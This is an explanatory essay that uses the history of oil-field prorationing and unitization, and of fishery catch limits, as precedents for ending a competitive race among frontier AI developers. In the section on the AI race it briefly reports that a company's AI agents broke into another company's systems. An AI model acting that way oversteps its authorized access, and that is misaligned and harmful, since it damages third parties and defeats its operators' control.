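# Oil-field unitization and the race to fish as precedents for ending an AI race

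## What is a race to extract, and why compare AI development to one?

A race to extract is a contest in which several parties draw on one resource and each owns only what it has already taken. From the second half of the nineteenth century, American oil producers raced to drill wells along the edges of their neighbours' land. Fishing crews have similarly hurried to fill their holds before the season closed. The haste cost them money, but they kept it up because whoever slowed down left more for everyone else. Governments responded, with uneven results. For oil, they used compulsory limits on output (prorationing) and unitization, which puts a whole field under one operator. For fishing, they used zones reaching 200 nautical miles from the coast and catch shares, which give each fisher or firm a secure part of the season's total catch.

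In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading artificial intelligence companies described their industry in similar terms, writing that society may need to slow AI development but that each company is under pressure not to slow down alone. If the comparison holds, the long experience with oil and fish is relevant to how such a race can end.

### The rule of capture

A landowner can leave coal underground for fifty years and still own it, because coal stays in place, but oil and gas flow. *Minimizing the Environmental Impact of Oil and Gas Development* (Pierce, 2009) traces the law's treatment of oil and gas partly to early judges' mistaken belief that oil ran in underground streams and would be lost forever unless someone took possession of it at once. The judges borrowed from the law on wild animals, under which a hunter owns a fox only after catching it or otherwise bringing it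 under control.

Under the rule of capture, oil, gas or fish belong to whoever first brings them under control. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court gave the rule its classic wording in *Westmoreland & Cambria Natural Gas Co. v. De Witt* (1889). According to Cane's case summary, *Westmoreland & Cambria Natural Gas Co. v. De Witt et al*, the company had drilled a well on land belonging to a man named Brown and then held the gas in reserve. Brown leased the land to another company and tried to have the first one removed. The judges had to consider what it means to possess gas that is still underground, and they classed it, with oil and water, among "minerals *ferae naturae*" (of a wild nature). A landowner owns the gas while it stays in his land and under his control. If a neighbour drills on his own land and the gas flows into his well, "it is no longer yours, but his," as quoted in Valentine (2018),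 *Fracking Trespassers*.

*Barnard v. Monongahela Natural Gas Co.* (1907) shows how harsh the rule could be. According to Quimbee's *Barnard v. Monongahela Natural Gas Co*, one company held the exclusive right to drill on two adjoining farms and paid the landowners for the gas it extracted. The company drilled on James Barnard's farm, 35 feet from the boundary by Valentine's account, and struck gas. Its later well on the farm of Daniel and Elizabeth Barnard produced none. The couple sued, arguing that the company was draining the gas from under their land, and lost. The trial court, whose decision the state Supreme Court affirmed, asked what a neighbour could do and answered, "Nothing, only go and do likewise." The court conceded that this "may not be the best rule". Daniel and Elizabeth Barnard could not do likewise, because they had already signed away the right to drill.

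Pennsylvania's courts kept applying the rule of capture as extraction technology improved. In 1900 they allowed a driller to use a pump even though it cut the output of neighbouring wells. In *Briggs v. Sw. Energy Prod. Co* (2020), the state's Supreme Court left the rule in force for companies that fracture shale to release gas, provided they do not physically enter the neighbour's ground.

The same principle applies to fish in open water, since nobody owns a fish until someone catches it. There is an important legal difference, however, which the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Ohio Oil Company v. Indiana* (1900) by comparing gas with game animals. Any member of the public may try to take game, but only the owners of the land above a gas field may drill into it. A state may forbid people to take wild animals at all, because the public owns them, whereas forbidding landowners to drill would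 take their property. The state may still stop one owner from wasting the common supply or drawing an undue share of it, and the court upheld an Indiana law against waste on that ground. States therefore had the legal power to restrain the oil race well before most of them made serious use of it.

### Why oil moves, and why haste strands it

Underground fluids move from high pressure to low. A well opens a low-pressure path to the surface, so oil and gas flow toward it from all around, even across property lines. An owner who leaves his oil in the ground gradually loses it to neighboring wells. His traditional remedy, as the Pennsylvania Supreme Court noted in *Briggs*, is to drill an "offset well" of his own, which draws oil back. GEO ExPro's *Who Owns the Oil* reproduces a 1903 photograph of the result at Spindletop, an early Texas field, with a street of derricks standing almost against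 one another.

The same pressure lifts the oil. In many fields, natural gas is dissolved in the oil, like carbon dioxide in a closed bottle of soda water. *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation* (Libecap and Wiggins, 1985) explains that when many owners pump hard at once, pressure falls and the gas comes out of solution. Because the gas is lighter, it travels faster than the oil and leaves the reservoir first, which uses up the remaining pressure even sooner. The oil left behind is thicker and harder to move. Some of it never comes out, and producers can recover much of the rest only by pumping it or by injecting water or gas to push it toward the wells, which costs far more per barrel.

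On the Kelly-Snyder field in Texas, extraction on numerous separate leases cut the underground pressure by 46 percent between 1947 and 1952. How much oil is lost through such fast pumping is harder to establish. Libecap and Wiggins cite a 1940s estimate from the trade journal *Oil Weekly* that fields of this type would yield two to five times as much if their owners ran them as single units from an early stage. That range is wide and comes from a trade paper, but there is no doubt that fast pumping reduces the total amount of oil recovered, as well as affecting who gets it.

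### Common pools, open access and lost rent

Economists call an oil reservoir or a fish stock a common pool, meaning a resource that several parties draw on, where what one takes is lost to the others. Some common pools have a closed group of users, such as an oil field, where only people with land or leases above it can drill. Others are under open access, so anyone with the equipment may join in, as was once true of most sea fisheries. A closed group can at least try to reach an agreement, but under open access any restraint by the present users makes room for newcomers.

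The standard analysis of open access is *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource: The Fishery* (1954), by the Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon. It explains how open access eliminates rent, the value that a resource yields above the cost of obtaining it. A sole owner of a fishing ground would add boats only as long as each extra boat raised the value of the total catch by more than the boat cost to run. A newcomer to an open fishery instead compares his costs with the *average* catch per boat, since that is roughly what he will land, and ignores how his arrival lowers everyone else's catch. Boats therefore keep arriving until the average catch only just covers the cost of a boat, at which point the fishery as a whole earns no rent.

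An invented example shows how open access can eliminate a fishery's profit. Suppose that a boat costs 10 to run for a season and that, when *n* boats are fishing, each lands fish worth 30 − *n*. A sole owner would maximize profit by sending out 10 boats. Each would land fish worth 20, so the catch would be worth 200, the boats would cost 100, and the profit would be 100. Under open access, boats would keep joining until each earned only enough to cover its cost, which happens at 20 boats. The catch would still be worth 200, but the boats would now cost 200, leaving no profit.

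This loss of a resource's net value through the costs and damage of competing for it is called rent dissipation. In fishing, Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith, in *Slowing the race to fish*, find it in oversized boats and engines, gluts that push fresh fish into cheap frozen and canned products, and the risks crews take to get out first. They add that a limit on the industry's total catch can leave fish for the future without reducing the incentive to hurry, and may even strengthen it. In the oilfields, the waste was surplus wells. Libecap and Wiggins cite an American Petroleum Institute estimate that unnecessary wells on the East Texas field alone had cost more than $200 million by 1937.

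According to Pierce, a rational owner pays for such a well because the alternative, not drilling, earns him nothing. The damage to the reservoir falls largely on other people, so he drills as long as he expects to capture enough oil to cover the cost of the well and a return on his money, even if his neighbours lose many times what he gains.

### Two owners above one pool

In the simplest case, two owners pump from a single oil pool. If both pump slowly, the pool yields 100 units and each gets 50. If one pumps fast and the other slowly, damage to the reservoir cuts the yield to 80, of which the fast owner gets 65 and the slow one 15. If both pump fast, the yield is 60 and each gets 30.

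| | Baker pumps slowly | Baker pumps fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Adams pumps slowly** | Adams 50, Baker 50 | Adams 15, Baker 65 |
| **Adams pumps fast** | Adams 65, Baker 15 | Adams 30, Baker 30 |

Adams does not know what Baker will do, but he gets 15 more units by pumping fast either way. If Baker pumps slowly, Adams gets 65 by pumping fast and 50 by pumping slowly. If Baker pumps fast, Adams gets 30 by pumping fast and 15 by pumping slowly. Baker faces the same figures, so both pump fast and get 30 each, although each would get 50 if both pumped slowly. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

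This can happen even if neither owner is greedy or short-sighted. Talking does not solve it, because each owner would still gain 15 units by breaking a promise to pump slowly. A fine of more than 15 units for pumping fast would change the outcome. With a fine of 20, Adams would get 45 from pumping fast against a slow neighbour and 10 against a fast one, so slow pumping becomes the better choice in both cases. Both owners then get 50, and nobody pays the fine. A single operator running the whole pool would also choose the slow rate, since it would bear all of the damage. The example assumes that the two owners choose only once and that an inspector can tell fast pumping from slow. In real oil fields and fisheries, the second condition often did not hold.

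### The race among AI developers

A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds the most capable AI models of its time. American examples include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. On July 28, 2026, employees of these and other companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints in full. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They ask the U.S. government to support an international effort to build the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they do not call for a slowdown now. The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 by August 2 (Willison,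 2026). They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter.

The signatories say that "intense competitive pressure" on every company and every country keeps any one company from slowing down by itself. Experts told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that a developer acting alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals, and that the companies want outside verification and the same rules for all at the same time. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) adds that Washington and the industry fear losing the lead to China. These accounts call for caution because, by one count that thezvi quotes, the signatories made up about 4 percent of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind,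 and because "We cannot stop alone" is a convenient belief for a company. According to Axios, OpenAI had just paused some of its own training after its AI agents broke into another company's systems. Still, people who profit from the AI race, including some who run it, describe it much as an oilman of 1900 might have described the race for oil.

Published comparisons between AI and overfishing appear mostly in blog posts and forum discussions, and some of them stress the differences. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (act65, 2025) grants that overfishing looks like a prisoner's dilemma in the short run, but argues that the game changes once the damage is plain enough to make cooperation visibly worthwhile. It argues that with artificial general intelligence, the warning signs would come too slowly or not at all, and the gain from defecting would be far larger. This objection matters because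 depletion is what led many oil producers and fishers to accept controls. No published work seems to use oil-field unitization as a model for AI, so any parallel between them is new and untested. The comparison with oil and fishing depends on when coercion ended a race to extract, and on whether the same conditions hold for AI.

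## What ended the race to drill for oil?

State governments ended most of the race to drill for oil through prorationing, which gave each field and well a maximum output called an allowable. The system took hold in Texas between 1928 and 1935. By then private agreements had failed on most of the large fields, the governor had sent soldiers into one of them, and Congress had banned illegally produced oil from interstate trade. Prorationing slowed oil production, but for decades it still rewarded owners for drilling unnecessary wells.

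### Private agreements on five fields

Oil companies knew that racing cost them money, and some tried to stop without the state's help. *Contractual Responses to the Common Pool* (Libecap and Wiggins, 1984) compares the companies' efforts on the five largest fields discovered in Oklahoma and Texas between 1926 and 1935. The companies could have sold their leases to one owner or unitized the field, but either option required them to agree in advance on what each tract was worth. Limiting the field's output and dividing that output among the firms was easier, because every firm stayed in business and the shares could change later.

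Libecap and Wiggins expected large firms to favour such limits and small firms to resist them. A firm with 70 percent of a field's output bears roughly 70 percent of the damage from its own fast pumping, while a firm with 1 percent bears almost none. Small firms also depend more on oil that drains in from neighbouring land, because their own few acres hold little.

To measure how far a few firms dominated a field, Libecap and Wiggins calculated the number of equal-sized firms that would give the same concentration. They squared each firm's share of the wells, added the squares, and divided 1 by the total. In September 1927, six firms had 17 completed wells on the Yates field in west Texas. The Mid Kansas Oil Company had 12 and the other five firms had one each. The squares of these shares add up to about 0.52, which gives a result of 1.9, so Yates was about as concentrated as a field split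 between two equal firms. Very small firms hardly affect this measure, so the actual number of firms matters too.

| Field | Equivalent number of equal-sized firms | Actual number of firms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yates | 1.9 | 6 | Private agreement within two months, fully kept |
| Oklahoma City | 5.0 | 10 | Private agreement within a month, later replaced by state quotas |
| Hendrick | 10.0 | 18 | No complete private agreement; firms complied with state quotas |
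| Seminole | 14.0 | 27 | No complete private agreement; firms complied with state quotas |
| East Texas | 64.6 | 147 | No complete private agreement; firms defied state quotas |

The Yates firms agreed on the spacing of wells, the field's total output and each firm's share, and they hired an umpire to check compliance and settle disputes. At first every well had the same quota, but firms responded by drilling more wells, so they switched to quotas based on acreage. They held output below 150,000 barrels a day, which was clearly far less than the field could produce. Its estimated capacity was 4 million barrels a day by October 1928, though that figure is too high because it came from running each well wide open for a short time, and pressure would have dropped if all the wells had run together. In 1928 the firms asked Texas to enforce their agreement, even though it was working, because they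 feared prosecution under the antitrust laws, which restrict agreements among competitors.

On the neighbouring Hendrick field, firms drilled almost without restriction from the discovery in June 1927 until May 1928. One well for every 80 acres would have drained the field quickly, but they drilled one for every 10 acres. At $57,000 a well, they spent $456,000 on each 80 acres instead of $57,000. They also had to build more tanks, which raised Hendrick's storage capacity from 5.3 million to 11 million barrels in the first five months of 1928, at a cost of $3.8 million. Yates, which had more oil, needed storage for only 783,000 barrels, at a cost of $274,000. Hendrick also lost so much underground pressure that its owners had to start pumping early, which added about 10 cents to the cost of a barrel.

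The Oklahoma City field started out much like Yates. When bargaining began in December 1928, a single company held 67 percent of the acreage, and the operators soon agreed to limit drilling. But the field turned out to extend under the city, where the land was divided into small lots. By September 1929 the larger operators were asking the state for enforceable quotas. Another 57 firms arrived between December 1929 and February 1932, most with fewer than five wells, and violations of the state's quotas increased.

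Libecap and Wiggins conclude that private agreements needed a concentration equivalent to fewer than five equal-sized firms, and that state enforcement worked at about 10 to 12. With more firms, the state needed troops. Five fields are too few to establish exact thresholds, and Oklahoma City and Seminole do not quite fit these. The general pattern is more convincing, partly because drilling costs do not explain it. Wells were cheap on both Yates and East Texas, which had opposite results. The findings are somewhat encouraging for a race with only a few leading participants, such as the one in AI, but the Oklahoma City agreement broke down after new firms arrived.

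### East Texas and the limits of state power

In October 1930 C. M. "Dad" Joiner, a 71-year-old prospector, struck oil on Daisy Bradford's farm in Rusk County, Texas. The Texas State Library and Archives Commission's *The Oil Wars* dates the discovery to October 3, while the Railroad Commission of Texas' *History of the Railroad Commission 1866-1939* gives October 9. The field was 43 miles long and five miles wide, the largest found until then. The land above it belonged to many small owners, and a well cost only about $26,000, so small firms moved in quickly. By early 1933 the field had more than 1,000 firms and 10,000 wells.

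All this oil reached the market during the Great Depression. According to the Railroad Commission's *Railroad Commission Milestones*, the price fell from $1.10 to 10 cents a barrel. The Texas State Library and Archives Commission reports a low of two cents in the summer of 1931, when a barrel cost about 80 cents to produce. Many operators had already paid for their wells, so they kept producing.

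The Railroad Commission, an elected body of three that Texas had created in 1891 to regulate railroads, was responsible for restraining them. The legislature had given it authority over oil conservation in 1919. In August 1930, two months before Joiner's discovery, the Commission had limited the whole state to 750,000 barrels a day. That system had relied on the cooperation of a few large producers, but East Texas had hundreds of small ones. Humble, one of the largest oil companies in the state, offered to build a pipeline and buy fairly from everyone if the operators would accept 20-acre units, but they refused.

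In April 1931 the Commission issued its first order for East Texas. The order limited the field to 90,000 barrels a day, rising to 130,000 over several months, according to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission. Former governor Dan Moody and newspaper editor Carl Estes promptly obtained an injunction against it. The Commission's chairman complained that such cases could take up to two years, during which operators could "run their wells wide open, get neighbors' oil" and ruin the field. An operator who lost in court could still keep the oil he had pumped in the meantime.

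Output that summer is uncertain. According to the Commission's chronology, the field was producing a million barrels a day by May 1931, but this is probably too early. A Texas State Library and Archives Commission page on Governor Ross Sterling gives an average of just over 300,000 barrels a day for June. Libecap and Wiggins report 738,035 in August and a peak of 1.07 million in May 1933.

The Commission's legal authority was also weak. Texas prohibited the waste of oil, but a 1929 law excluded "economic waste", such as producing so much that the price collapsed. On July 28, 1931, a federal court struck down the East Texas order, ruling that the Commission was really trying to control prices. In August the legislature, which was already in special session, gave the Commission more power to prevent physical waste, such as damage to the reservoir, but expressly forbade it to limit output to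 market demand.

Some producers then called for martial law. According to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission, 1,200 of them met in Tyler on August 14 and voted for it unanimously. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Sterling v. Constantin* (1932) recounts that Governor Sterling proclaimed on August 16 that the oil counties were in "a state of insurrection". About 1,100 soldiers arrived the next day and shut down every well. Time's *East Texas Prorated* reported that some 1,800 wells reopened after 19 days under a new limit of 225 barrels a day each. The price recovered to 85 cents a barrel.

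The soldiers gave the state the force it had lacked, but they did not give it legal authority. In October 1931 several operators sued, and a federal judge temporarily barred the Commission from holding their wells below 5,000 barrels a day. Governor Sterling got around the ruling by having General Jacob Wolters set limits by military order, first of 165 barrels, then 150, 125 and 100. In February 1932 a three-judge federal court ruled against Sterling, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld that decision on December 12. The lower court had found no riot, no insurrection and no interference with the courts apart from Wolters' own refusal to obey the injunction, so Sterling's declaration of an emergency did not exempt him from the federal court's ruling.

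The Commission issued its third East Texas order a week after the February ruling, limiting each well to 75 barrels. Operators ignored it and waited for the courts to strike it down. Armed men turned inspectors away, and court injunctions delayed all 19 of the Commission's prorationing orders during 1932, according to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission.

But opinion in the field was changing. Operators could see the reservoir losing pressure, and even Estes, who had fought the first order, now wrote that low prices and falling pressure were driving out the small firms he defended. In June 1932, 90 percent of East Texas operators signed a request for prorationing. The U.S. Supreme Court had removed one legal obstacle in May by upholding Oklahoma's limits in *Champlin Refining Co. v. Corporation Commission*. The remaining obstacle was Texas's ban on limiting production to market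 demand, which a federal court cited in October when it struck down the Commission's February order. On November 12 the legislature repealed the ban and authorized the Commission to estimate reasonable market demand and divide it among the state's producers.

The Market Demand Act gave the Commission the authority it had lacked. But two years after Joiner's discovery, Texas still had no reliable way to make thousands of operators comply.

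### Hot oil

Oil produced above the legal limit was known as "hot oil". It sold at a discount, and once it was mixed with legal oil, nobody could tell the two apart. Hot-oil producers drained oil from under their neighbours' land, which put pressure on the neighbours to cheat too. The Commission was badly equipped to stop them. In 1931 it had one engineer and no geologists, and some of its poorly paid inspectors took bribes. The Supreme Court's ruling against martial law left it without armed support to control 9,300 wells, by the Texas State Library and Archives Commission's count. In the spring of 1933 saboteurs dynamited pipelines, and by May the price had fallen to four cents.

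Texas gradually made cheating harder to hide. The Commission introduced detailed reporting on production and transport in September 1932. In May 1933 a new law, meant to ensure accurate measurement, set penalties for obstructing inspections. From March 1934, violating orders made under that law was a felony. The courts were also becoming more supportive of the Commission, and in January 1934 federal judges upheld its order cutting East Texas output by about 300,000 barrels a day.

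State officials still had little control over oil once it crossed the state line. Section 9(c) of the National Industrial Recovery Act, a New Deal law passed in June 1933, allowed the president to ban interstate shipments of oil produced in violation of state limits. Franklin Roosevelt imposed the ban on July 11 (U.S. Supreme Court, *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*, 1935). The ban relied on the states' quotas, so the federal government did not have to set its own for any field. Libecap and Wiggins date effective control of East Texas to these federal measures. Earlier efforts to control the field, apart from the military occupation, had failed.

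In January 1935 the Supreme Court struck down Section 9(c) in the *Panama* case because Congress had given the president power to make law without a standard for using it. The justices did not rule that Congress lacked the power to ban shipments of hot oil, and in February Congress wrote the ban into statute with the Connally Hot Oil Act. In May, Texas passed a law that declared hot oil contraband and allowed the state to seize and sell it.

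Another problem was competition among the states. If Texas cut its output and Oklahoma did not, Oklahoma's producers could take Texas's customers. Several oil states negotiated the Interstate Oil Compact in February 1935, the Texas legislature approved it in April, and Congress gave its consent in August. The members promised to prevent physical waste of oil and gas. The compact gave them a place to coordinate, but it could not impose a quota on any state, and its text disclaimed any purpose of fixing prices.

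Operators also found it harder to gain delays by suing. In 1935, Texas introduced faster appeals for cases against the Railroad Commission of Texas. According to the Commission's *History of the Railroad Commission 1940-1959*, the U.S. Supreme Court held in 1940 that federal courts should not substitute their own findings of fact for the Commission's.

Ending the race to drill required separate remedies for the state's weak authority, its limited ability to detect cheating, weak control of interstate sales and slow courts. Any one of these problems had been enough to keep producers racing.

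### How an allowable worked

Under market-demand prorationing, the Commission estimated the demand for Texas oil at current prices, divided that amount among the fields, and divided each field's share among its wells. In September 1931 it set the East Texas total at about 400,000 barrels a day. Divided equally among some 1,800 wells, that came to roughly 222 barrels each, close to the 225 that the Commission allowed.

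The formula for dividing a field's permitted output determined who gained from drilling. Suppose a field is allowed to produce 1,000 barrels a day. Adams has 90 acres and nine wells, and Baker has 10 acres and one well. Baker then drills four more wells, bringing the field's total to 14.

| Formula | Baker's allowable with one well | Baker's allowable with five wells |
|---|---|---|
| Equal quota per well | 100 | 357 |
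| Half by wells, half by acreage | 100 | 229 |
| Acreage only | 100 | 100 |

The field produces 1,000 barrels in every case. Under the per-well formula, Baker's new wells bring him another 257 barrels a day, all taken from Adams' share. Adams can win back his share only by drilling too, and if he does, both have paid for wells that add nothing to the field's output. Under the acreage formula, neither has any reason to drill more.

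Libecap and Wiggins argue that states adopted per-well quotas because small firms would not otherwise agree to limits. Acreage quotas would have ended small firms' gains from draining oil from their neighbors' land, and quotas based on past output would have frozen their shares. Cranfill, a small firm with 5 percent of the acreage but 9 percent of the output on the Hendrick field, was a leading opponent of limits there. The Commission settled on a formula that counted wells and acreage equally, and small firms soon drilled more wells. When Texas took over enforcement on the Yates field, it replaced the private acreage quotas with the same formula, and firms immediately drilled 51 more wells at a cost of $750,000.

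In East Texas, the small firms opposed even per-well quotas. Seven firms that challenged the Commission's quotas in court had a combined 94 acres and produced about 50,000 barrels a day. That was roughly 500 barrels per acre, compared with a field average of 10, and most of the oil had drained from under other people's land. Of more than 50 firms that sued over the limits or appeared on lists of violators between 1931 and 1933, only one was among the field's 24 largest.

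Firms drilled an average of 110 new wells a week in East Texas over the year and a half after the September 1931 order. To limit total output, the Commission had to keep cutting each well's quota, which fell from 225 barrels a day to 37 by December 1932. Texas law guaranteed 40 barrels a day to high-cost wells that needed pumps. Some owners therefore spent $3,500 to put a pump on a well that flowed without one, so that they could produce a few extra barrels a day.

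Texas had a well-spacing rule from 1919, Rule 37, that might have prevented much of this drilling, but the Commission could grant exceptions to protect the owners of small tracts. Engineers told a congressional committee in the 1930s that 3,000 wells could have drained East Texas. The committee reported that prorationing had contributed to the drilling of 23,000 unnecessary wells, at $26,000 each. That total, nearly $600 million, is about three times the American Petroleum Institute's estimate for 1937, so the exact waste is uncertain, though very large by either estimate.

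This bias lasted for decades. In 1961 the Texas Supreme Court threw out a formula for the Normanna gas field that allocated one-third of the allowed production by well and two-thirds by acreage, according to the Railroad Commission of Texas' *History of the Railroad Commission 1960-1979*. The formula had given a 0.3-acre tract a disproportionately large share compared with its 230-acre neighbour. The court rejected a similar formula the next year. The Commission responded by allocating Normanna's gas by acreage, with special provision for small tracts whose owners could not otherwise afford a well.

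### Conservation or cartel?

Critics have long argued that prorationing was price-fixing. A cartel is a group of sellers that agree to restrict output to raise prices. *State Non-Utility Regulation of Natural Gas Production, Transportation and Marketing* calls Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana "the U.S. version of the OPEC cartel" from about 1930 to 1970, comparing them to the later organization of oil-exporting countries. The three states held about three-quarters of American reserves in the early 1960s, and their restrictions were very similar. By then each state limited a well to a percentage of its full allowable, called the market-demand factor. In 1965 the factor was 29 percent in Texas, 33 in Louisiana and 27 in Oklahoma, so a Texas well with a full allowable of 200 barrels a day could produce 58. Texas alone had enough market power to affect prices, since its Commission controlled 35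 to 45 percent of the country's oil and gas from 1930 to the 1970s, according to *Origins of the Texas Railroad Commission's Power to Control Production of Petroleum* (2011).

There is also direct evidence that officials wanted higher prices. When Governor William Murray sent troops into Oklahoma's fields in August 1931, he announced they would stay until oil reached a dollar a barrel. A news cable from Texas that month, reprinted in Papers Past's *Martial Law*, reported that the shutdown there was expected to push the price to a dollar or more. Sterling and Wolters later testified that their orders had nothing to do with prices, but both had ties to large oil companies. Sterling was a former president of Humble, and Wolters had spoken for the Texas Company, later Texaco, at the legislature's special session. The Texas Observer's *Background of the Oil Majors' Texas Power* (1959) recalls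 that some independent producers described the governor's "conservation" as "organized thievery".

The conservation argument for limiting output to demand is that it prevents physical waste. Oil that nobody will buy has to be stored in tanks, where it can evaporate, leak or burn, and rapid production damages the reservoir. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in the *Champlin* case and treated any effect on prices as incidental. Libecap and Wiggins cite evidence that controlled fields lasted longer. After 15 years, ten fields discovered before regulation were producing an average of 8.6 percent of their peak output, compared with 73.9 percent for ten discovered afterwards. The comparison exaggerates the benefit, because regulation also held down the peak, and the figures don't show how much more oil the controlled fields eventually yielded.

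Estimates of prorationing's overall effect on costs disagree. The economist Morris Adelman, who considered prorationing inefficient and wanted fields run as single units, calculated in 1964 that it raised the industry's costs by $4 billion a year. Industry sources from the late 1940s claimed that, compared with an unrestricted race, it saved about $10 billion a year by preventing 100,000 unnecessary wells. These estimates are less contradictory than they look, because prorationing could have wasted billions and still been much better than the race. The industry's figure deserves more suspicion, since it came from companies that benefited from higher prices.

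Both sides are partly right. In East Texas in 1931, a limit that raised the price also protected the reservoir, so the two purposes were hard to separate. By 1965 the difference was clearer. A limit meant only to protect a reservoir would depend on its maximum efficient rate, the fastest rate of production that does not reduce total recovery, and would not have to change with the market. Geology alone probably doesn't explain a factor of 29 percent. Texas also exempted its least productive wells from deep cuts, so expensive wells kept pumping while cheap ones stood idle much of the time. The exemption protected small producers, but it is hard to justify as a way to prevent waste.

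### Full allowables in 1972 and the refusal of 2020

By the early 1970s demand had outgrown what Texas could produce, leaving no surplus to hold back. On March 16, 1972, the Commission set the market-demand factor at 100 percent, effective from April. It kept limits on East Texas at first while it considered whether that field should produce more. The factor stayed at 100 percent until November 1976, when, according to the Railroad Commission of Texas, the commissioners cut it to 99 percent, mainly to press the federal government to encourage energy conservation and domestic drilling.

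Even with a full allowable, each well was still limited to its scheduled maximum, and the spacing rules remained in force. Since 1962 the statewide standard had been one well per 40 acres, at least 467 feet from the edge of a lease and 1,200 feet from the next well. Owners could therefore produce their full allowables without going back to the crowded derricks of the 1930s.

The Commission faced the question again in 2020, when the coronavirus pandemic sharply reduced demand for oil. On March 30 two producers, Pioneer Natural Resources and Parsley Energy, asked it to bring back prorationing. The commissioners held hearings in April and dismissed the request in May (Sigler and Shelton, 2020, *Impressions from the TRRC's Historic Decision Against Prorationing*). That left companies to decide how much to cut their output.

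## Why was it so hard to run an oil field as one unit?

Prorationing slowed the race for oil, but it left each field divided among competitors who could still gain by drilling more wells. Unitization ends that competition. The owners hand their production rights to one firm, the unit operator, which runs the whole reservoir and pays each owner an agreed share of the net revenue. No competitor is drawing from the same reservoir, so the operator can limit drilling to the wells the reservoir needs.

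Few American owners ran their oil fields as single units. In 1947 the economist Joe Bain reported that no more than a dozen of some 3,000 oil pools had complete units, and that only 185 had even partial ones. Libecap's *Open-Access Losses and Delay in the Assignment of Property Rights* (2008) quotes Bain's complaint that this was difficult to understand, "even admitting all obstacles of law and tradition". Unitization was hard mainly because owners had to bargain over their shares. It spread much further where governments made that bargaining easier or let a majority overrule the rest.

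### What a unit could save

Early in a field's life, a unit saves money on wells and maintains the underground pressure. Later, it lets the operator inject water or gas to push out oil that the natural pressure can no longer lift. Injection drives oil across property lines, so an owner who paid for it alone might push his own oil into a neighbour's well. In a unit he wouldn't lose out this way, because the owners share the revenue.

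Rogers (2011), in *Significant Cases in Oil and Gas Law*, estimates that ordinary production recovers 10 to 30 percent of the oil and gas in a field, and that injection and similar methods usually raise the amount recovered by 30 to 60 percent. With these methods, a field that would otherwise yield 20 percent of its oil would yield 26 to 32 percent.

The changes that raised output could be simple. In the West Cement Medrano field in Oklahoma, the unit's operator plugged the wells that brought up the most gas per barrel of oil, produced from the others, and returned the gas to the reservoir instead of selling it. According to Libecap and Wiggins, by 1951 the unit was producing 70,000 barrels a day more than the separate owners would have, and the extra oil was worth $180,000 a day.

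Owners recover less oil when a unit covers only part of a field. In 1957 the trade magazine *Oil and Gas Journal* estimated that they recovered 44 percent of the oil in fully unitized fields and 39 percent in partly unitized ones. On a reservoir holding 100 million barrels, the difference is 5 million barrels, worth more than $15 million at the time.

Libecap and Wiggins also note that in 1980 the United States had 88 percent of the world's producing wells but produced only 14 percent of its oil. The average American well produced 16 barrels a day, compared with 71 in Canada and 13,124 in Saudi Arabia. These figures exaggerate the losses from failing to unitize, because Saudi Arabia also had far larger fields and state quotas had long protected the least productive American wells. The evidence from individual fields is better, and it leaves little doubt that the owners as a group were giving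 up a great deal of money.

### Why bargaining broke down

In *Oil field unitization*, Wiggins and Libecap (1985) trace most of the failures to differences in what each firm knew about the value of the leases. Their companion article describes the bargaining in more detail. They drew on records from 1948 to 1975, including the confidential files of one of the largest producers in Texas.

The firms had to set each owner's share before the unit began, and they could not revise it later. While owners produce separately, a lease's output gives some indication of its value. Once a unit starts, the operator closes some wells, uses others for injection and changes the direction oil flows underground. Nobody can then tell which lease a barrel came from, or which lease would have produced it without the unit. Libecap and Wiggins found that units did not adjust shares after operations began, so a firm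 that accepted too small a share would keep it for as long as the unit lasted.

Yet the firms had no reliable way to calculate the right share. They could count wells and look up past production, but a lease's value also depended on how much oil lay beneath it, how easily that oil moved and how much was flowing in from neighboring leases. Engineers could examine only the rock near each well, so they had to guess at the rest, and their methods differed. On the Prentice field in west Texas, estimates of porosity, the fraction of the rock made up of small spaces that can hold oil, differed by 60 to 100 percent, so one engineer might credit a lease with up to twice as much room for oil as another. Such disagreements helped delay unitization at Prentice for nine years.

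Each firm also knew things about its own lease that others could not check. Output depends partly on how a company runs its wells, which only its own records show. Rivals had good reason to distrust those records, because a firm could increase its share by making its lease look better.

An owner who thought that the public data undervalued his lease could gain by waiting. Suppose that a field will earn 1,000 in total if its owners form a unit now and 900 if they form it in two years. Cole, a small owner, would get 2 percent based on the public data, but his private records suggest that two more years of production will prove his lease worth 3 percent. If they are right, he gets 27 by waiting instead of 20 by joining now, while the other owners together get 873 instead of 980.

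A firm with half the field would need its share to rise from 50 percent to more than 55.6 percent for the same delay to be profitable. That is unlikely for a firm with many leases, because the data will probably undervalue some and overvalue others. Libecap and Wiggins therefore expected large firms to push for units and small firms with good leases to stay out. The most productive leases were the most likely to be left out, since they would last longest and were hardest to value. Owners who knew their leases were worth less than the public estimates were eager to join on those estimates.

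The other owners could in principle have paid Cole to join. But offering extra money for undervalued leases would have given every owner a reason to claim that his was undervalued. An owner could also accept the estimates and still refuse to sign until the others offered him more. MacDonald's *Land Tenure Patterns and Unitization Legislation* describes the typical field as a few dominant companies surrounded by smaller ones with tracts along the edge. The dominant companies gain most from a unit, so the edge owners are in a good position to demand a premium. MacDonald adds that companies disliked giving up control of their wells, because an oil company that operated none was not taken seriously.

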